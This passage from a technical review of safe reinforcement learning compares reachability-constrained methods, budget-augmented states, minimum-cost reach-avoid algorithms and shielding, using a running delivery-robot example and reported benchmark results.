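A run from s never enters F if this value is zero or negative. The feasible set is the set of states from which some policy achieves this, so it excludes states where a car is already going too fast to stop in time.

For a given policy, the safety value satisfies V_g(s) = max{g(s), V_g(s′)}, where s′ is the next state under that policy. The older equation for safety alone minimises over actions at each step, so it describes a policy that stays as far from danger as it can and ignores the reward. Yu and colleagues only need the safety value of the policy they are training. That policy can choose whatever earns the most reward when it is well inside the feasible set, and has to take the safest action only at the edge.

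The objective is therefore to maximise reward subject to V_g(s) ≤ 0 from start states inside the feasible set, and to make the worst violation as small as possible from start states outside it, where a violation is inevitable. The algorithm doesn't know the feasible set in advance, so it uses a neural network to learn a penalty weight λ(s) for each state, and raises the weight wherever the policy breaks the constraint. Where no policy can satisfy the constraint, the weight would grow forever, so Yu and colleagues cap it at a large number. The safety term then outweighs the reward at those states, as the objective requires.

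Minimising the worst violation gives little guidance to an agent that can no longer avoid a violation. A car that is bound to scrape a wall gets no credit for avoiding a lighter scrape on the way there, and it has no particular reason to return to safety afterwards. Ganai, Gong and colleagues raise both points in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and minimise the discounted sum of violations instead. They prove that, without randomness and with the discount factor γ close enough to 1, their optimal policy returns to the feasible set whenever some policy can.

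Their method, RESPO, also works in random environments, where a state is rarely either completely safe or doomed. It learns the probability φ(s) that a run from s ever enters F:

φ(s) = max{1_F(s), E[φ(s′)]}

Here 1_F(s) is 1 if s is in F and 0 otherwise. Let φ* be this probability under a policy with the lowest possible discounted cost. RESPO then maximises, on average over start states,

(1 − φ*(s)) V(s) − φ*(s) V_c(s)

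where V is the expected discounted reward and V_c the expected discounted cost. It also requires V_c(s) to be zero "with probability 1 − φ*(s)". If nothing is random, φ* is either 0 or 1, and the formula splits into the same two cases as before. For states in between, it mixes the two aims.

At the mailroom door φ* is 0, because a robot that waits will never hit anyone. RESPO's constraint therefore allows no expected cost there, and the robot has to stay where it is. Yu and colleagues' condition has the same effect if we extend it to random outcomes by forbidding any chance of a collision. Both methods let the robot forgo a delivery because they treat it as a source of reward.

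In simulated tasks, RESPO generally earned the most reward among the safety-constrained methods while keeping violations low. In one task, where a robot has to press the right buttons among moving obstacles, the method of Yu and colleagues earned slightly more reward but had more than three times as many violations. Ganai and colleagues also tried an ordinary Lagrangian method with a budget of zero. It had few violations but earned almost no reward, presumably because the penalty keeps rising when some violations are unavoidable.

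### Carrying the budget in the state

A designer may be willing to accept some cost as long as no single run exceeds a limit. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, enforce such a limit by adding the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and after each step with cost c it becomes

z′ = (z − c)/γ

Dividing by γ rescales the remaining budget for the next step, because later costs are discounted. The agent incurs the ordinary task cost while z is zero or positive, and a large penalty n at every step once z is negative. With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy stays within the budget with probability 1 if any policy can do so at finite task cost. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values for finite n approach those of the exact problem as n grows. The method changes only the environment, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. One trained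 policy can also handle many budgets, because the budget is part of its input.

Under these formulas, the penalty is the same whatever the agent does after the budget is gone, so the agent has no reason to limit further damage. RESPO is better in this respect. As with a discounted CMDP budget, the agent can also get round the limit by waiting, because the remaining budget grows while it waits. For example, if the delivery robot has a budget of 0.03, with a collision cost of 1 and γ = 0.9, it can wait for 33 steps and then take the corridor, where a collision on the next step has a discounted cost of only 0.028. This policy satisfies the constraint with probability 1 even though its collision risk is 0.10. Without discounting, no finite wait would be enough.

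Another option is to limit the probability of failure from each state. A natural rule is to take the action with the highest reward among those whose failure probability is within the limit, or the least dangerous action if there are none. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) shows that an agent learning by this rule may never settle on a policy.

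In their example, an agent chooses between moving left, towards a failure state, and right, towards a second state from which it may reach the goal. Suppose each move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and the opposite way otherwise. From the second state, the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.2 and otherwise returns to the first. Each step has a cost of 1, so failing quickly has a lower total cost than taking a long route to the goal. Suppose also that the failure probability may not exceed 0.9. If the agent plans to go right from then on, a single move to the left gives a failure probability of 0.889, which is within the limit, and ends the run sooner, so the agent switches to left. But always going left fails with probability 0.952, which exceeds the limit, so the agent switches back to right and the cycle repeats.

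This example cycles only when the limit is above two thirds, and nobody would set such a limit for a real robot, but the cause is more general. An action's safety depends on what the policy does later, and the policy changes in response to the estimate of safety.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, avoid this circularity by judging each action by the lowest cost that could follow it. Their method learns offline, from recorded data, because trial and error is out of the question in settings such as ship navigation in the Singapore Strait. It works in two stages:

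1. Ignoring the reward, it learns V_C(s), the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from s, and Q_C(s,a), the lowest achievable after taking action a first.
2. It then maximises reward using only actions with Q_C(s,a) ≤ δ, where δ is the current budget.

In a deterministic environment, δ can simply be the remaining budget, which the agent updates as in Sauté RL. In a random one, bad luck may lead to a state whose unavoidable cost is more than what is left. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget after each step with a softer rule:

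δ′ = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s,a))/γ

The soft rule gives each next state enough budget to cover its own unavoidable cost, plus any slack the last action left. With a starting budget of 0.03 and γ = 0.9, the delivery robot may take the detour, which has an expected discounted cost of 0.028, but not the corridor, which has 0.09. In the passage, its budget is 0.033. If it then hits someone, which has a cost of 1, the soft rule raises the budget to 1.002, while plain subtraction would leave 0.037. If it docks, the budget falls to 0.002.

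The guarantee still concerns an average, because the budget rises after bad luck. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that every policy restricted to the allowed actions keeps its expected discounted cost within the original budget. Their soft rule can be stricter than a CMDP, because it excludes some policies that satisfy the average constraint. In the example, the soft rule blocks the corridor, while the optimal CMDP policy takes it in about 3% of runs, which raises the discounted reward from 0.623 to 0.632. The soft rule also removes the odd effect of the risk-free side door. Each start state gets a budget of 0.05, so safe runs from the side door no longer allow more runs through the corridor.

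On a benchmark of 38 offline tasks, the method's average cost was 57%, 67% and 81% of the budget in the three groups of tasks. Of the four other methods in the main comparison, only one also stayed within budget on average in all three groups. That method earned slightly less reward than the first in two groups and much less in the third, which consisted of driving tasks.

In the ship navigation task, Brahmanage and Kumar's method succeeded in 88% of cases, compared with 73% for the best competing method. Its rate of close encounters with other ships was 0.26, slightly below the human expert's 0.30. The method with the lowest rate, 0.11, never succeeded. A limit on close encounters alone can't rule out such a policy. Brahmanage and Kumar's method doesn't require arrival either, so it has to learn from the reward and the recorded voyages that ships should reach their destinations.

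### The smallest allowance that still reaches the goal

*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) requires the agent to reach the goal and minimises the cost of getting there. It too assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Its method, RC-PPO, adds two variables to the state. A violation bit y is −1 until the run enters F and 1 from then on. An allowance z starts at some value z₀ and falls by the cost of each step.

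The agent then has a new goal: to be in G with y = −1 and z ≥ 0. A run that meets this goal has arrived, has never been unsafe, and has spent at most z₀. The task is now one of pure reachability, with no separate safety condition, and a single margin measures progress towards the new goal:

max{l(s), Cy, −z}

Here l is the target margin and C is a positive constant. A run's value is the lowest margin it attains, and the run succeeds if this value is zero or less. The minimum cost of reaching the target safely equals the smallest z₀ from which success is possible.

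Suppose the robot can take a ramp that uses 5 units of charge, a lift that uses 8, or a shortcut that uses 3 but passes through F. With an allowance of 10, it can reach the new goal by ramp or lift. With 6, only the ramp works. With 4, the robot has enough charge only for the shortcut, which sets the violation bit, so it can't succeed. The smallest workable allowance is 5, and the policy for that allowance takes the ramp.

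RC-PPO first trains one policy and one value function for many allowances, drawn at random from a range. It then uses bisection to search for the smallest allowance at which the learned value still indicates success. In Sauté RL the designer sets the budget, whereas in RC-PPO the designer only has to give a range wide enough to contain this allowance. If an error in the learned value makes the chosen allowance even slightly too small, the policy may save energy by never reaching the goal.

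Another weakness, which So and colleagues mention, is that a policy that fails harmlessly can have the same value as one that crashes, so the method doesn't always prefer the harmless failure.

One of their tests is to swing a pendulum upright with a weak motor at the lowest energy cost. These methods all reached the goal in every run:

| Method | Additional cost | Additional cost with large control noise |
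|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 35.3 | 132.9 |
| RESPO | 92.0 | 179.2 |
| PPO, low weight on cost | 97.7 | 150.2 |
| SAC, low weight on cost | 156.3 | 270.5 |
| Contrastive RL, which ignores cost | 228.3 | 261.1 |

PPO and SAC are standard learning algorithms, which So and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of reward and cost. RC-PPO had a lower cost because it swung the pendulum back and forth to build up energy, which took longer but required less force.

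The pendulum task has no unsafe states, so this result concerns only reaching and cost. The choice of budgets may also have put the constrained methods at a disadvantage. So and colleagues set three budgets, equal to RC-PPO's average cost, a third of it and a tenth of it, and report RESPO's results only for the middle one. If RC-PPO's cost is close to the minimum, then no policy can reach the goal at a third of that cost, ignoring discounting. RESPO was therefore probably trying to satisfy constraints that conflicted with its reward for reaching the goal.

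To check that they hadn't chosen bad weights for the competing methods, So and colleagues trained PPO with many combinations of arrival reward (from 2 to 20,000), penalty for not being at the goal, and weight on cost. RC-PPO gave a better combination of reach rate and cost than any PPO policy in this search.

### Can a constrained MDP express the problem?

So and colleagues conclude that the minimum-cost reach-avoid problem "cannot be posed as a CMDP". They support this with a small example in which half of all runs start in state A and half in state B:

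| Start | Action | Result | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | reaches a goal | 10 | 10 |
| A | right | reaches a goal | 20 | 20 |
| B | left | reaches a goal | 30 | 20 |
| B | right | never reaches a goal | 0 | 0 |

The lowest-cost policy that always arrives goes left from both states, at an average cost of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20. The rewards were chosen by So and colleagues to encourage arrival.

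Suppose first that the agent maximises reward minus w times cost. From A, going left is worth 10 − 10w and going right is worth 20 − 20w, so the agent goes left only if w is above 1. From B, going left is worth 20 − 30w, and the agent goes left only if w is below two thirds, so no single value of w makes it go left from both A and B.

A cost budget doesn't help. With a budget of 20, the agent earns the most reward by always going right from A and going left from B in two thirds of runs. This earns 16.7 on average, compared with 15 for the policy that always arrives at the lowest cost. The paper prints 23.33 instead of 16.7, but this doesn't match its own numbers. Going left from both states isn't the best policy at any other budget either.

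In both versions, arrival is a reward. So and colleagues don't try the reverse, which is to minimise cost and make arrival the constraint:

minimise E[total cost] subject to P(reach a goal) ≥ 1

From B, only left satisfies the constraint. From A, both actions do, but left has the lower cost. The solution is therefore to go left from both states at a cost of 20, which is correct. This problem is also a CMDP, because the probability of arrival is an expected sum. The reward is now in the constraint and the cost is in the objective. Averaging over start states doesn't weaken the constraint when the threshold is 1, because the average can be 1 only if the probability of arrival is 1 from every start state that occurs. The CMDP can also include a set F of states to avoid, if F is absorbing.

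The failure is therefore specific to the surrogate problem that treats arrival as a reward, and doesn't extend to CMDPs in general. Even the surrogate works here with different rewards. So and colleagues acknowledge that some rewards would recover the right policy, but argue that finding them requires knowing the policy beforehand. In this example, it is enough to know that no necessary trip costs more than 30. If reaching any goal earns 40, going left is better from both A and B, since it is worth 30 from A and 10 from B, while going right is worth 20 and 0. The original rewards failed because they gave twice as much for the expensive trip from A as for the cheap one.

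The same holds for any problem with non-negative costs, no randomness and no discount, provided that the arrival reward exceeds the minimum cost of a safe trip from every start state that has one. If the runs in the search over reward weights used γ = 0.99, as So and colleagues' other PPO runs did, an arrival reward of 20,000 would lose about 200 with the first step of delay. Delaying the pendulum's arrival to save energy would then lose far more reward than it saved in cost. The search is good evidence that tuning the weights of a discounted algorithm doesn't work well in practice, but it doesn't show that the problem lies outside the CMDP framework.

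So and colleagues are right about the CMDPs that most learning algorithms solve, which discount every sum. A discounted constraint can't express "arrive with probability 1" unless there is a deadline. Omidi and colleagues' long-run averages express reach-avoid probabilities exactly but don't include a running cost. Undiscounted total costs can express both, but few deep learning methods for CMDPs are built for them.

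For thresholds below 1, easy start states can again offset hard ones, so the designer needs one constraint per start state. A separate cost limit for each start state, which So and colleagues also consider, would recover the right policy in their example. They point out that RC-PPO finds such limits automatically when it searches for the smallest allowance.

### Random environments

RC-PPO's allowance search has no direct counterpart when outcomes are random, because the cost of a trip then varies between runs and some runs fail. Pan and colleagues developed RAPCPO for this case. The algorithm is meant to minimise expected discounted cost wherever some policy can meet the threshold p, and to maximise the probability of success elsewhere.

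The algorithm needs a value function that gives the agent more to learn from than a rare success, and that still has some meaning as a probability. Pan and colleagues use

V(s) = max{g(s), min{l(s), γE[V(s′)]}}

with a particular choice of margins. The target margin l is −M in G and positive elsewhere. The safety margin g is M in F and −M everywhere else. The maximum and minimum clamp the value, so that it is always −M in G and M in F. Because F and G have the same scale, an expected value keeps a clear meaning even when outcomes are random. Pan and colleagues prove that whenever V(s) is negative,

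reach-avoid probability from s ≥ −V(s)/M

They call such a lower bound a reach-avoid probability certificate. The equation is a contraction, so it has a single solution for each policy.

Applied to the delivery robot with γ = 0.999, the formulas give these figures:

| | Corridor | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| True reach-avoid probability | 0.900 | 0.952 |
| Certified lower bound | 0.799 | 0.900 |
| Bound after correction for discounting | 0.800 | 0.905 |

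The certificate is safe to rely on but rather loose, and discounting causes little of the gap here. Because F has the value M, every collision cancels out a success. Without a discount, the bound is the probability of success minus the probability of a collision, which is 0.952 − 0.048 = 0.905 for the detour. The method therefore can't certify that the detour meets a requirement of 0.95, although the detour does meet it. When every run ends in G or F, a policy must succeed with probability at least 0.975 for the method to certify 0.95.

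Discounting matters much more for long trips. Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the bound by φ(s), the average of γᵀ over successful runs from s, where T is the number of steps to the goal. They use the result to guide training and state that it is not a certified bound.

If φ were exact, the corrected figure would still be a lower bound, because −V/M can't exceed the discounted success score, which is φ times the true probability. But a neural network has to estimate φ from successful runs, and an estimate that is too low makes the policy look more reliable than it is. For the detour, φ is about 0.994, but if the network estimated it at 0.90, the corrected figure would be nearly 1.

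RAPCPO uses the corrected figure to decide which states currently meet the threshold. It updates the policy to make success more likely at every state, and to lower the cost only at states that meet the threshold. If these two goals would change the policy's parameters in opposing directions, it removes the conflicting part of each update. Pan and colleagues prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy for this substitute problem, which is weaker than a guarantee that the final policy meets the original threshold.

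The clamped equation made learning much easier than the plain discounted one, which rewards only arrival. With the same amount of training and the same correction for discounting, it raised the reach rate from 32% to 94% for a simulated hopping robot and from 44% to 80% for a running one. Both tasks included 10% random noise in the robot's actions.

With the same amount of training, RAPCPO also had a higher reach rate than RC-PPO, at 78.5% against 62.3% in a navigation task and 88.7% against 74.0% in a task with a simulated aircraft. Both tasks are deterministic, so RC-PPO's assumption of deterministic outcomes can't explain the difference. In the cost comparisons, Pan and colleagues gave RC-PPO twice as much training, but RAPCPO still had lower average costs, including 43 against 65 for the hopping robot.

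Sauté RL also had fairly low costs, but often because its agents stayed in safe places and never finished the task. The limited cost here was energy, which the agent uses at every step, and a hard limit on energy in every run gives the agent an incentive to stay put.

As in the RC-PPO experiments, the competing methods' budgets came from the new method's results. Pan and colleagues set each budget to the average minimum cost that RAPCPO had achieved. They did this to give all methods a similar tolerance for cost, but a competing method then had to be about as efficient as RAPCPO to reach the goal within its budget. A comparison over a range of budgets would show whether the CMDP methods reach the goal more often with slightly larger budgets.

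The main experiments also used a threshold of only 0.5, which permits strange behaviour. If waiting has zero cost, the lowest-cost way for the delivery robot to succeed with probability 0.5 is to stay at the mailroom door in 44% of runs and take the corridor in the rest.

RAPCPO's policies didn't exploit the threshold like this. For the hopping robot, reach rates were high for every threshold from 0.1 to 0.7, probably because the algorithm keeps optimising for reliability even where the threshold is already met. At a threshold of 0 the robot hardly moved, and from 0.8 upwards the cost rose sharply with little gain in reliability. In practice, p has to be tuned, much like a penalty weight, and the resulting success rate measured afterwards. The reach rates of 78.5% and 88.7% are well above 0.5, but neither would meet a requirement of 0.95.

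## Shielding: blocking actions that put safety at risk

The methods described so far build safety into training, so the robot may hit people while it learns. Someone also still has to measure how reliable the finished policy is. A shield instead checks each action just before the robot carries it out, starting with the first training run. The shield needs a model of the environment, or enough data to build one.

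### Building an absolute shield

The strictest shields rule out any chance of entering F. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) constructs one from a safety specification in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. The model can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, and it needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the real environment might do.

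A program then treats the task as a game in which the environment can pick any outcome the model allows. It looks for the states from which the agent can stay out of F forever, whatever the environment picks. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this search, which runs backwards:

1. Mark every state in F as dangerous.
2. Mark any other state in which every available action could lead to a dangerous state.
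3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The unmarked states are safe, and the shield allows an action only if every possible next state is safe. The search takes time proportional to the size of the model, though the model can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

In the delivery example, step 2 marks the passage, because the robot's only option there is to keep going, and it might hit someone. Step 2 doesn't mark the mailroom door, because the robot can wait there. The shield therefore blocks the corridor, which might lead straight to F, and the detour, which leads to the passage. This leaves only "wait", so the robot is completely safe but never delivers a parcel.

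Absolute shields are more useful when some productive action is always safe. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve could therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield prevents the agent from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The agent's task is to save heating energy, but it isn't told how energy use depends on the water level. The shield doesn't need this information either, and it leaves the agent free to find the level that uses least energy by trial and error.

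### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Preemptive shields are easy to add to learning algorithms that already accept a list of forbidden actions, while post-posed shields work with almost any algorithm, including a policy that no longer learns. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then executes the first safe one.

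When a shield replaces an action, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from the result. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalising the blocked action or crediting it with the reward that its replacement earned. Crediting the blocked action makes it look as good as its replacement, so the agent may keep choosing it. In their 2025 overview, Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield executed.

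With either kind of shield, the agent can still maximise any reward the designer chooses. In effect, it faces an MDP with the unsafe actions removed, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here. For this to hold, the shield's rules must stay fixed during training, and the agent must be able to observe any memory the shield has.

In the tests by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents never broke the safety rules and usually learned faster than unshielded ones. In one grid world, an unshielded agent that received a large penalty for breaking the rules never reached the maximum reward.

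However, the shield has to stay on after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake. The shielded agents did better during training, but in most experiments their final policies were less safe than those of agents trained without a shield. An agent that never crashes has little chance to learn that crashing is bad. Penalizing agents for blocked actions did not solve the problem.

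The Lagrangian method for solving a CMDP needs no model, but it may exceed its budget many times before it converges. A shield does need a model, and it stays within its limit throughout only if that model is accurate. If the model omits a door through which people enter the corridor, the shield will let the robot drive into them.

### Keeping the goal within reach

A shield can also keep the goal reachable. It then checks whether the robot can still reach G without entering F, rather than whether it can avoid F forever. For an absolute guarantee, the shield allows an action only if every possible next state is in the reach-avoid set. When outcomes are random, it can require that the best achievable reach-avoid probability after the action is at least a threshold p.

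At the mailroom door, this probability is 0.90 after "corridor" and 0.952 after either "detour" or "wait". With p = 0.95, the shield therefore blocks only "corridor", and a robot that waits forever passes the check at every step. The simulation-based check proposed by Hsu and colleagues also allows a robot to wait forever.

A deadline prevents the robot from waiting indefinitely. Suppose the shield requires a 0.90 chance of delivery within 20 steps and accounts for the time remaining. The robot may then wait for up to 19 steps, because the corridor takes only one step and succeeds with probability exactly 0.90. On the last step, waiting would make delivery impossible, so the robot must take the corridor. The detour is available only while at least fourteen steps remain.

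If the task has no natural deadline, a designer could require progress instead. When the robot can force a safe arrival, each state has a worst-case number of steps to the goal, and the shield can block any action that might not reduce this number. This guarantees arrival but removes most of the agent's choices. Allowing a fixed number of steps without progress would be a reasonable compromise.

### A risk limit that renews itself

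Absolute shields are often too strict for real machines. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues give the example of sensors, which occasionally fail. A model in which sensors never fail is too optimistic, but if they may fail at any moment, the robot has no safe action. Probabilistic shields therefore accept some risk.

To state the usual rule, let R_min(s) be the lowest probability of ever entering F that any policy can achieve from s, and R_min(s,a) the lowest that is possible after taking action a first. The shield allows a if

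R_min(s,a) ≤ θ

for some threshold θ. At the mailroom door, the values are 0 for waiting, 0.048 for the detour and 0.10 for the corridor. A threshold of 0.05 therefore allows waiting and the detour, and a threshold of 0.03 allows only waiting.

Some shields use a relative threshold, comparing each action with the safest one available. The shield for Snake does this, so it always allows at least one action. But if the threshold is a multiple of the lowest available risk, it is zero when the safest action has no risk, and the shield blocks every action that has any. At the mailroom door, such a shield would block both routes however lenient its setting.

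A more serious problem is that the rule considers only the future. Suppose the robot makes 20 rounds of the building, and on each one it can either cut through a busy kitchen, with a 5% risk of a collision, or go around it with no risk. With θ = 0.05, the shield allows the kitchen on the first round, because the robot could go around on all later ones. On the second round, it allows the kitchen again for the same reason. A robot that uses the kitchen every time has a collision with probability

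1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Each action met the 5% limit, but the total risk is nearly 13 times that limit. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues present this as a design choice, since a shield could instead allow the risky action only if the agent hasn't taken it before, though it would then have to remember the agent's past actions.

A shield that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead has a further gap, because it cannot detect a danger just beyond that horizon until it may be too late to avoid. Designers often limit the horizon partly because even a tiny risk per step adds up to near certainty over unlimited time, so a shield that counted all of it would be almost as strict as an absolute shield.

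### Remembering the risk already taken

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) defines shields that can use memory. Such a shield receives the history of the run and the agent's proposed choice, which may be random, such as "detour with probability 0.63, otherwise wait". It returns that choice or a different one. A shield is safe if, with the shield in place, every agent's risk of ever entering F, measured from the start of the run, stays within a cap ν. It is maximally permissive if it never changes the behaviour of an agent that would have met the cap without it. An absolute shield has both properties for ν = 0.

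One of their shields keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken. Each choice adds

P(history so far) × [R_min(s,choice) − R_min(s)]

The first factor is the probability, given the agent's earlier choices, that the run reaches this point. The second is the increase in risk over the safest action. The shield allows choices until the total would exceed ν − R_min(start), and after that it allows only the safest actions. On the kitchen rounds, with a cap of 0.05, the robot can use the kitchen once, and then it has to go around it for the rest of the run.

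Heck and colleagues call this shield optimistic because it treats the agent as if it takes no extra risk outside the current run. Their pessimistic shield treats the agent as if it behaves as dangerously as possible everywhere else, so the agent must take enough safe actions before it is allowed a risky one. On the kitchen rounds, the pessimistic shield blocks the kitchen until the twentieth round, when only one risky trip is left and its 5% risk fits within the cap. Both shields keep the total risk at 5% here, but the optimistic shield allows the risky trip at the start of the run and the pessimistic shield allows it at the end.

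### Why no shield can have both properties

On other problems, memory of the current run is not enough. Suppose each run begins with a parcel for the east or west wing, with equal probability. On either trip, the robot can take a shortcut with a collision risk of 0.10 or a longer route with no risk. The cap is again 0.05.

A robot that takes the shortcut only on east trips has an overall risk of 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, which meets the cap. A maximally permissive shield must therefore allow the shortcut on east trips. It must also allow the shortcut on west trips, because a robot that takes it only on those trips meets the cap too. But the shield then allows a robot to take the shortcut on every trip, which raises its risk to 0.10 and exceeds the cap. If the shield blocks the shortcut in either wing, it interferes with a robot that was within the cap.

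Heck and colleagues use essentially this argument to prove that for every cap strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive. Their example has five states and no loops. The problem arises because the cap applies to all possible runs together, while a shield has access to only one. On an east trip, even a shield with perfect memory can't determine what the robot would have done with a parcel for the west wing.

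The optimistic shield allows both shortcuts, because each one adds 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 to the total on its own trip. This makes it maximally permissive but not safe. The pessimistic shield blocks both, so it is safe but stricter than necessary.

The optimistic shield does better in the original delivery example. It permits the optimal coin toss for a cap of 0.03, and if the toss comes up "stay", the robot must remain at the door. The shield is safe here because the robot has a choice only while it is still at the door, so there are no other branches where it could take further risk.

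### Adding permissions one at a time

Between these two extremes, Heck and colleagues look for what they call saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed anything more. In the two-wing example, one saturated shield allows the shortcut only in the east, and another allows it only in the west. Others divide the permission between the wings, for example by allowing the shortcut with probability up to one half in each.

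To construct one, they start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of what the agent has tried to do. For each entry, they work out the highest risk that any agent could reach if the shield also allowed that choice, and they add the choice if the risk is within the cap. If the log begins with a shortcut in the east wing, they add it and must then reject the shortcut in the west wing. The order of the log therefore matters, because an early choice of little value can use up the risk allowance that a better one needs.

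The shield can also start without a log and add permitted choices while the agent is working, but it must add them only after each run ends. If it added choices during a run, it would permit the east shortcut on an east trip and the west shortcut on a west trip, and the total risk would again be 0.10.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models. One of the agents maximised reward and ignored safety. With a cap of 0.2, that agent gave these results, where each percentage is the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed:

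| Task | Risk without a shield | Absolute shield | Local rule | Shield that grows online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 0.125 | risk 0, 2% | risk 0.125, 74% | risk 0.125, 94% |
| Power management | 0.479 | risk 0, 77% | risk 0.479, 100% | risk 0.062, 87% |
| Drone delivery, small | 0.240 | risk 0, 21% | risk 0.240, 100% | risk 0.160, 54% |
| Drone delivery, large | 0.912 | risk 0, 16% | risk 0.139, 92% | risk 0.197, 73% |

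The local rule, which here allows an action if it adds no more than a fixed amount of risk, blocked nothing in two of the tasks, and the agent exceeded the cap both times. In the large drone task, the agent happened to stay within the cap, and the rule allowed more than the new shield did, but this could be known only by calculating the result for that agent. The pessimistic shield was too strict to be of much use, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the local rule.

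The new shields depend on the agent producing the same histories repeatedly. When an agent chose its actions at random in the small drone task, the growing shield allowed about 72% of them, the same as the absolute shield, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history. Shields that ignore the history can generalise faster. They often allowed as many actions as the other shields or more in the power management task, but were often much stricter in other tasks.

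The shields need a moderate amount of computation. The absolute shield processed between 2200 and 2900 queries per second, and the growing shield between 700 and 1800. The growing shield used between 72 and 432 megabytes of memory, and the absolute shield at most 11. When Heck and colleagues built their shields from logs, most came close to their final permissiveness within 40,000 steps. The largest model had 87,000 states, though, and the method needs exact transition probabilities for all of them.

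### Dividing the risk in advance

An agent that tells the shield its plans can avoid the dilemma. In Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the shield carries a remaining risk budget y, which starts at the cap. Along with each action, the agent has to say how much of the budget it assigns to every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice under two conditions:

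- The average budget after the step, weighted by the transition probabilities, is at most y.
- No state receives less than the lowest risk that the agent can achieve from there.

In the two-wing example, the robot has to divide its budget of 0.05 before it learns where the parcel is going. It can assign 0.10 to the east and 0 to the west, and take the shortcut only on east trips. Or it can assign 0.05 to each wing and take the shortcut on half the trips to each. It can't assign 0.10 to both, because the average would exceed the budget.

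When the model is exact, every agent that follows these rules meets the cap, and under mild conditions the rules don't lower the best reward that a safe agent can earn. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because a shield as Heck and colleagues define it must allow or block an action without information about what the agent would have done elsewhere, whereas here the agent has committed itself beforehand. However, the shield no longer works with every agent, since the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act.

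The budgets resemble those of Brahmanage and Kumar, but in their method a fixed rule sets the next budget. Here the agent can save its risk budget for the places where it gains the most reward. In the delivery example, a robot that has tossed "stay" has no budget left, so replanning can't lead to a second toss.

### Shields from sampled transitions

An earlier version of this shield, in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court, 2025), required the designer to know the transition probabilities that matter for safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate them from samples instead. For each transition, they compute a range that contains the true probability with high confidence, and the shield uses the worst-case probabilities within these ranges. If all the ranges are correct, every policy the shield allows also meets the cap in the real environment.

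The worst case can be far from the truth when data are scarce. Suppose that 1000 samples from the passage contain 10 collisions and 200 arrivals, exactly in line with the true probabilities. The 95% range for a collision then reaches up to 0.0183, and the range for an arrival reaches down to 0.1756. The worst-case risk of the detour is

0.0183/(0.0183 + 0.1756) ≈ 0.094

which is about twice the true 0.048. Under a cap of 0.05, the shield would let the robot take the detour in only about half of all runs. It would need roughly 200,000 samples from the passage before it could allow the detour every time. The true risk is so close to the cap that even small errors matter. With a cap of 0.10, the first 1000 samples would have been enough.

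To exclude rare accidents, the method also needs to know either which transitions are possible or the lower bound p_min on their probabilities. It needs a simulator that can sample every action in every state, because the shield provides no protection until the samples have been collected.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested robust shields on two versions each of three environments, including a simplified Pacman, using from 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair and an overall confidence of 95%. In one Pacman version, no shield could meet the requirement when there were too few samples. Otherwise the robust shields met their safety thresholds, and as the samples increased, their rewards rose towards those of a shield based on the exact probabilities. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact earned good rewards but often violated the threshold when data were limited.

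These safety figures come from only 15 test episodes for each of three training runs. The episodes are enough to reveal a bad shield but far too few to confirm a threshold such as 0.95, so the main evidence for the robust shields is the proof.

### Learning the shield during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a simulator. The agent explores the real environment, and every 1000 episodes the method re-estimates the transition probabilities and computes a new shield. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

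A cautious shield can prevent the agent from gathering the data that would show the shield to be too cautious. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield whenever it explores, which happens on 5% of steps. When they confined exploration to the allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. Because the agent can ignore the shield while exploring, the method can't guarantee safety during training.

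The shield follows the local rule with θ = 0.05 and a limited horizon. It does not account for risk that the agent has already taken. If no action meets the threshold, it allows any action whose safety is within 0.01 of the safest action's. In a simulated aircraft task, the shield used this fallback most of the time, and the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes on average.

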